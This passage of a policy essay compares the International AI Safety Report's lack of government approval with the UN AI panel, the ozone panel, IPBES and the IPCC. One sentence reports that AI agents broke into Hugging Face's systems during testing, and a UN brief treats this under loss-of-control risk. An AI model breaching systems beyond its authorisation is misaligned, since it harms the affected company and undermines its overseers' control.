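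No named critic seems to have publicly attacked the narrowing of the Report's scope, but a sceptic could see a political motive in its timing. In February 2025, the month planning began, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later, the Report, which the institute helps to run, had dropped bias too. Leaving it out may also have made the Report less irritating to the new American administration, though the United States withdrew its name anyway.

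This reading relies on a coincidence of dates, and the other cuts don't fit it very well. The edition also lost its chapters on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration, just before a summit in India. In his foreword, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. A report designed to please the summit's host would have kept those chapters. Bengio's own explanation, which is also simpler, is therefore more likely.

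The procedure allowed Bengio to drop four subjects without a vote, so nobody had to defend the decision to the countries that cared most about them. It would also have allowed a chair with worse reasons to drop them.

### How much of the case is documented

The strongest version of the argument from convenience has six steps, and only the first three rest on documents:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
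| The UK chose the Chair and supplied the staff because it was hosting the summit | Founding statement |
| Countries promised support before the UK published the rule on the Chair's final authority | Dates of the statement and the rules |
| The next summit set the deadline for the first publication | Founding statement |
| The UK wanted to avoid the delays of the Franco-Canadian panel | Inference from its membership |
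| Many governments would have refused, or taken too long, to approve a text on AI risks | Inference |
| The founders left out government approval for that reason | Inference |

The fifth step is plausible. The governments at Bletchley included China and the United States, which compete in AI, and an advisory seat let both take part without endorsing anything. But Sunak said all of them had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI's risks, so they were able to agree on at least some wording in 2023.

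The sixth step is the weakest, because a government that fears the findings would find a veto more convenient than an advisory role. Under the Report's rules, it can only dissent in a footnote or withdraw. If the founders had cared only about keeping governments comfortable, they could have promised to leave out any passage a participating country objected to. Every government could then have signed the result, though it would probably have been bland.

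The procedure has also outlasted the circumstances that made it convenient. Sunak left office in July 2024, and the Labour government kept the same Chair and kind of advisory panel. Governments still did not approve the 2026 edition, even though there was a full year to produce it. Someone who favours insulation can take this as a sign that the founders meant the arrangement to last, but inertia would explain it equally well, especially as the UK doesn't seem to have revised its 2024 rules.

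Convenience explains the host's role well, since the UK could choose a chair and lend him staff immediately, and no one has argued that a single government's institute is the best place to protect scientists from governments. It explains the Chair's independence less well, because Bengio says he wanted that for its own sake. Not requiring government approval probably served both convenience and independence. The UK needed a report by May, Bengio wanted independence, and the other governments could join without committing themselves to the result.

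Correspondence from the three months between the Bletchley summit and the publication of the rules could help decide between the two explanations. If another country asked for a vote on the text and British officials refused because of the Seoul deadline, the case for convenience would be strong. If Bengio turned down an offer of government approval, insulation would be the better explanation.

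## What other assessment bodies show

Unless that correspondence becomes public, the best test of the three explanations is to compare the Report's procedures with those of other bodies that assess research for governments. The UN Scientific Panel studies the same technology at the same time, but the UN General Assembly created it, so convenience for Britain can't explain its rules. The Montreal Protocol's science panel covers the ozone layer, where research moves more slowly and scientists largely agree. IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, works with patchy and disputed evidence. Of these three, only IPBES has governments approve its summaries line by line.

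### How the UN set up its panel

UN member states agreed to create the panel in September 2024, as part of a wider agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, they then negotiated its terms for several months. They adopted the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its main rules are:

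- Forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 names, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations. The General Assembly appoints them.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
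- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.
- The panel writes one summary report a year and may add briefs on particular themes. Its work has to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during the five-week open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 40 selected come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. On 3 March 2026 they elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism. The resolution gives neither co-chair the final say over wording.

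The panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year, when member states can give their views, and the panel presents its annual report at a new yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments do not approve, adopt or accept the text at either, and the resolution gives them no power to approve it. The United Nations states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", but this may refer only to UN staff, because it comes from an answer about the panel's secretariat.

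In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether states filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel's formal rules are clearer, and even require members to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The Report's 2024 rules do not require this of government nominees. But Tucker and colleagues are right that outsiders can't check for informal pressure, because the panel has not published a record of its deliberations.

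The governments kept control of the mandate instead. They limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. They can also reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. A government can't edit a finding it dislikes, but it can argue for a narrower mandate or for ending the panel.

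The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a milder alternative to IPCC approval, in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes recording dissent. The General Assembly did not create such a council. It is unclear whether the negotiators considered the idea, but they had months to give themselves some formal say over the text and did not do so.

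### A first report in 17 weeks

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 17 weeks after its first meeting. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). At the launch, Ressa said that the members had written the report "in about a month and a half", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*.

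This is close to the pace of the Report's interim edition, which came out 15 weeks after the UK published the rules. The UN panel worked at that speed with elected co-chairs and 40 members who had to agree among themselves, which is good evidence that a fast assessment does not need one person to make the final decision.

But an open selection takes time. The members' term began on 12 February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, so the panel had no members for the first 24 weeks after the resolution. The preliminary report came 44 weeks after the resolution, compared with 28 weeks from the Bletchley statement to the interim edition.

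The panel also saved time on review. Its account of the process mentions no round of comments from governments or outside experts, and presents the text as a foundation for consulting such experts later. The members seem to have been the only reviewers. Even the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report went to an advisory panel and a few outside organisations for review. The UN text shows at least one sign of haste, in a disclaimer that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

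Under the same disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point. At the launch, however, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". If the disclaimer is accurate, some findings had less than full support, and readers can't tell which. The panel lists seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and productivity. The list is useful, but it shows gaps in the evidence more than disagreements among members.

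Tucker and colleagues similarly criticize the panel's report for presenting a smoothed consensus without explaining how members decided contested points, even though the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. They recommend calibrated uncertainty language, published responses to expert feedback and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The IPCC already has versions of all three. Both AI bodies lack the first two, which suggests that deadlines or habit explain this better than anything particular to the UK.

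Ressa's account of the drafting is also relevant to the charge that governments dilute IPCC summaries. When 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, she said, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim". She added that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". As co-chair, she had reason to present the report as cautious. But if she is right, any large group that works by consensus will tend towards moderate wording, whether or not diplomats take part.

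Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget and colleagues (2024) warned against this kind of body. They thought a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the discussion of AI risks and still not gain the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. Their concern about dilution has not held up very well so far. According to the preliminary report, the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and Tucker and colleagues think the report gives such risks too much prominence.

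The panel has since also published between annual reports. On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, about AI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face this summer while OpenAI was testing them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief appeared as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders gathered in New York. The UN's equivalent of a Key Update therefore also had a diplomatic deadline, which the panel would probably have missed if governments had had to approve the brief. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

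### How governments received it in Geneva

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue, where the UN convened all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the meeting. The European Commission's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

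The American position had been more hostile in February, when the General Assembly appointed the members. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that a US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The United States has now distanced itself from the IPCC, whose summaries it helped to approve, from the Report, on which it could only advise, and from a UN panel with two American members. How much control a procedure gives governments seems to have made little difference to this administration.

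Tanner and colleagues do not describe any government accepting or rejecting the findings, and the rules did not call for either. Governments' priorities also differed somewhat from the panel's. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

At a closed discussion two weeks later, some participants said that the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the Geneva debate abstract. Tanner and colleagues could not name the speakers, so it is unclear whether any worked for a government. According to the *Preliminary Report* web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report should inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Governments may have clearer views by then.

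The UN panel weakens the argument that the International AI Safety Report doesn't go through government approval because this was convenient for the UK. The panel had no British deadline to meet, and member states still left the text to the experts. Convenience could still be a reason in a broader sense, because governments may agree more easily to create a panel when nothing it writes commits them. Comparing the two bodies also can't separate the effect of AI's pace from that of weak scientific agreement, since both bodies face the same amount of each.

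The UN panel is not independent of the Report either. Bengio helps to lead both. Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee on the Report's advisory panel in July 2025, is a member of the UN panel. The UN panel's preliminary report uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" and cites the Report's 2026 edition. When the brief on the Hugging Face breach came out, Bengio explained it with nearly the same three conditions for loss of control that organise the Report's 2026 chapter.

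### The Montreal Protocol's science panel

In the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 (reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat) requires these countries, called the Parties, to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, the Parties must convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they cover. The panels "report their conclusions" to the Parties within a year of starting work. Article 6 includes no step for the Parties to approve those conclusions.

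The panel's working method has no such step either. *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* describes how four co-chairs plan the scope and choose the authors with help from an international group of researchers. Each chapter's draft goes by mail to several reviewers. The scientists then meet for a week to agree on the conclusions of each chapter and finalise the executive summary. Governments usually spend about as long on an IPCC summary, so the main difference is who takes part.

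Governments give their input before the writing starts. The Parties adopted the terms of reference for the 2018 assessment at a meeting in Dubai in 2015, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* shows that the first terms, from 1989, listed chapters on subjects such as polar ozone, limited each to 50 to 100 pages and called for a ten-page executive summary that policymakers could understand. The Parties left the wording of the summary to the scientists.

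The Parties also discuss the finished reports. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports* (2023), the agenda for a July 2023 meeting in Bangkok included presentations by the panels and a discussion of the issues they raised. The Parties can decide at such meetings how to respond to a finding, but they do not rewrite it.

The first round was a partial exception. In 1989 the Parties set up a working group to review the reports of what were then four panels, combine them into one synthesis and recommend changes to the treaty (UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989)). Governments therefore helped prepare that synthesis, though not the science panel's own report. In later rounds the panels have prepared the synthesis themselves.

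The ozone panel shows that an assessment body can lack approval for reasons other than a fast-moving subject or weak scientific agreement. Its four-year schedule would leave ample time for an approval session, and its authors could defend most sentences with strong evidence. The early years are a weaker test, because researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985 and the field was still changing quickly when the Parties wrote the first terms. But the Parties have not added approval in the decades since, when neither pace nor disagreement would have prevented it.

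Governments have also used ozone science for decades without approving the text of the assessments, which, according to NOAA, provide the scientific basis for the Parties' decisions. This bears on the argument that governments are more likely to use findings they have approved. But governments are committed to the ozone process in other ways, because they request each assessment, set its questions and belong to a treaty that obliges them to consider the answers. No such treaty covers the Report, so governments may not use it as much even if its procedures are similar.

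### IPBES

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), whose members are governments, assesses research on nature and its benefits to people. At their third plenary session, in Bonn in 2015, the members adopted procedures for preparing its reports (IPBES) and modelled the process for approving summaries on the IPCC's.

IPBES also uses "approve" and "accept" as the IPCC does. In July 2022 its plenary approved the summary of an assessment of the values of nature and accepted the chapters, according to the biodiversity network BES-Net. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Final Versions of IPBES Nexus and Transformative Change Summaries for Policymakers* records that member states approved two more summaries at a later session. The IPBES guide to assessments also provides for contact groups.

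The most recent example is from February 2026, when the plenary considered an assessment of business and biodiversity. CIEEM, a British association of ecologists, expected "line-by-line scrutiny" to run over the weekend (*IPBES-12*, 2026). One of the assessment's key messages was that the conditions in which businesses operate are not always compatible with a just and sustainable future (IISD's *IPBES Launches Business and Biodiversity Assessment*). The wording is cautious, but the message may not be comfortable for governments that set many of those conditions.

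Much of the evidence IPBES assesses is uneven or open to dispute. Its guide for authors has a four-part scheme for describing confidence in words, a scale for likelihood and a table of the sources of low confidence (IPBES). The values assessment was especially difficult because people who agree on the facts about a forest can still disagree about its worth and how to measure it. Governments approved the summary of that assessment line by line.

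Weak or uneven agreement therefore does not rule out approval. The IPBES example does not show that approval leaves uncertain findings intact, and some may have become vaguer, as in Berlin. IPBES is also an easier case than AI in one respect, because biologists can count species and measure forest area, whereas much of the dispute about advanced AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

The IPBES record also supports the founders' best argument about time, that preparation takes much longer than approval. The plenary began planning the values assessment in 2013 and approved it nine years later in a seven-day session. That was an extreme case. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the usual IPBES cycle at about three years, but even that is longer than it took to publish all three editions of the Report.

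### Reading the five cases together

The table compares these bodies with the Report and the IPCC. The entries for pace and agreement are rough judgements about each subject as a whole.

| Body | Pace of the subject | Scientific agreement | Who set its terms | Governments approve the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Fast | Weak on many risks | UK | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | Fast | Weak on many risks | UN General Assembly | No |
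| Montreal Protocol science panel | Slower | Strong | Parties to the treaty | No |
| IPBES | Slower | Uneven | Member governments | Line by line |
| IPCC | Slower | Strong now, weaker in 1990 | Member governments | Line by line |

Of the five bodies, only the IPCC and IPBES have governments as members, and only there do governments approve the summaries. The other three consist of experts who write for governments. Neither the pace of the subject nor the level of agreement explains this difference, because slow-moving subjects and strong agreement appear in both groups. The link between membership and approval is close to circular, since governments that make up an organisation will naturally want to vote on what it publishes. But it suggests that approval follows from an earlier choice about what kind of body to create, and that the founders of the Report had largely made that choice when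 they asked one scientist to chair it.

Governments still approve IPCC reports, even though climate negotiators have their own treaty and conferences. Having somewhere else to argue, such as the meetings of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol or the Global Dialogue, is therefore not enough to make governments give up approval.

The comparison is least informative about pace. No body in the table both covers a fast-moving subject and has governments approve its text, so the cases can't show whether that arrangement would work. Neither AI body has governments approve its text, which is consistent with the pace of AI being the reason, but also with the UN having simply followed the Report's example.

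Copying is a problem for the other cases too. IPBES took its approval procedure from the IPCC, so its founders' choice is weak evidence that they had weighed how hard it is to approve uncertain findings. The copying matters less for judging whether the procedure is feasible, because governments did approve the summaries, whatever their reasons for adopting the rule. The ozone panel is the most independent of the three comparisons. The Parties wrote its first terms in 1989, when the IPCC was a year old and had not yet published an assessment. The UN Environment Programme had helped to found the IPCC and also served the ozone treaty, yet the two bodies were given different procedures at about the same time.

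Five cases are also very few given how many ways these bodies differ. The ozone treaty dealt with a limited group of chemicals, climate policy affects almost every industry, and a few companies hold much of the evidence on advanced AI. Any of these differences could have influenced how much control governments wanted over the text.
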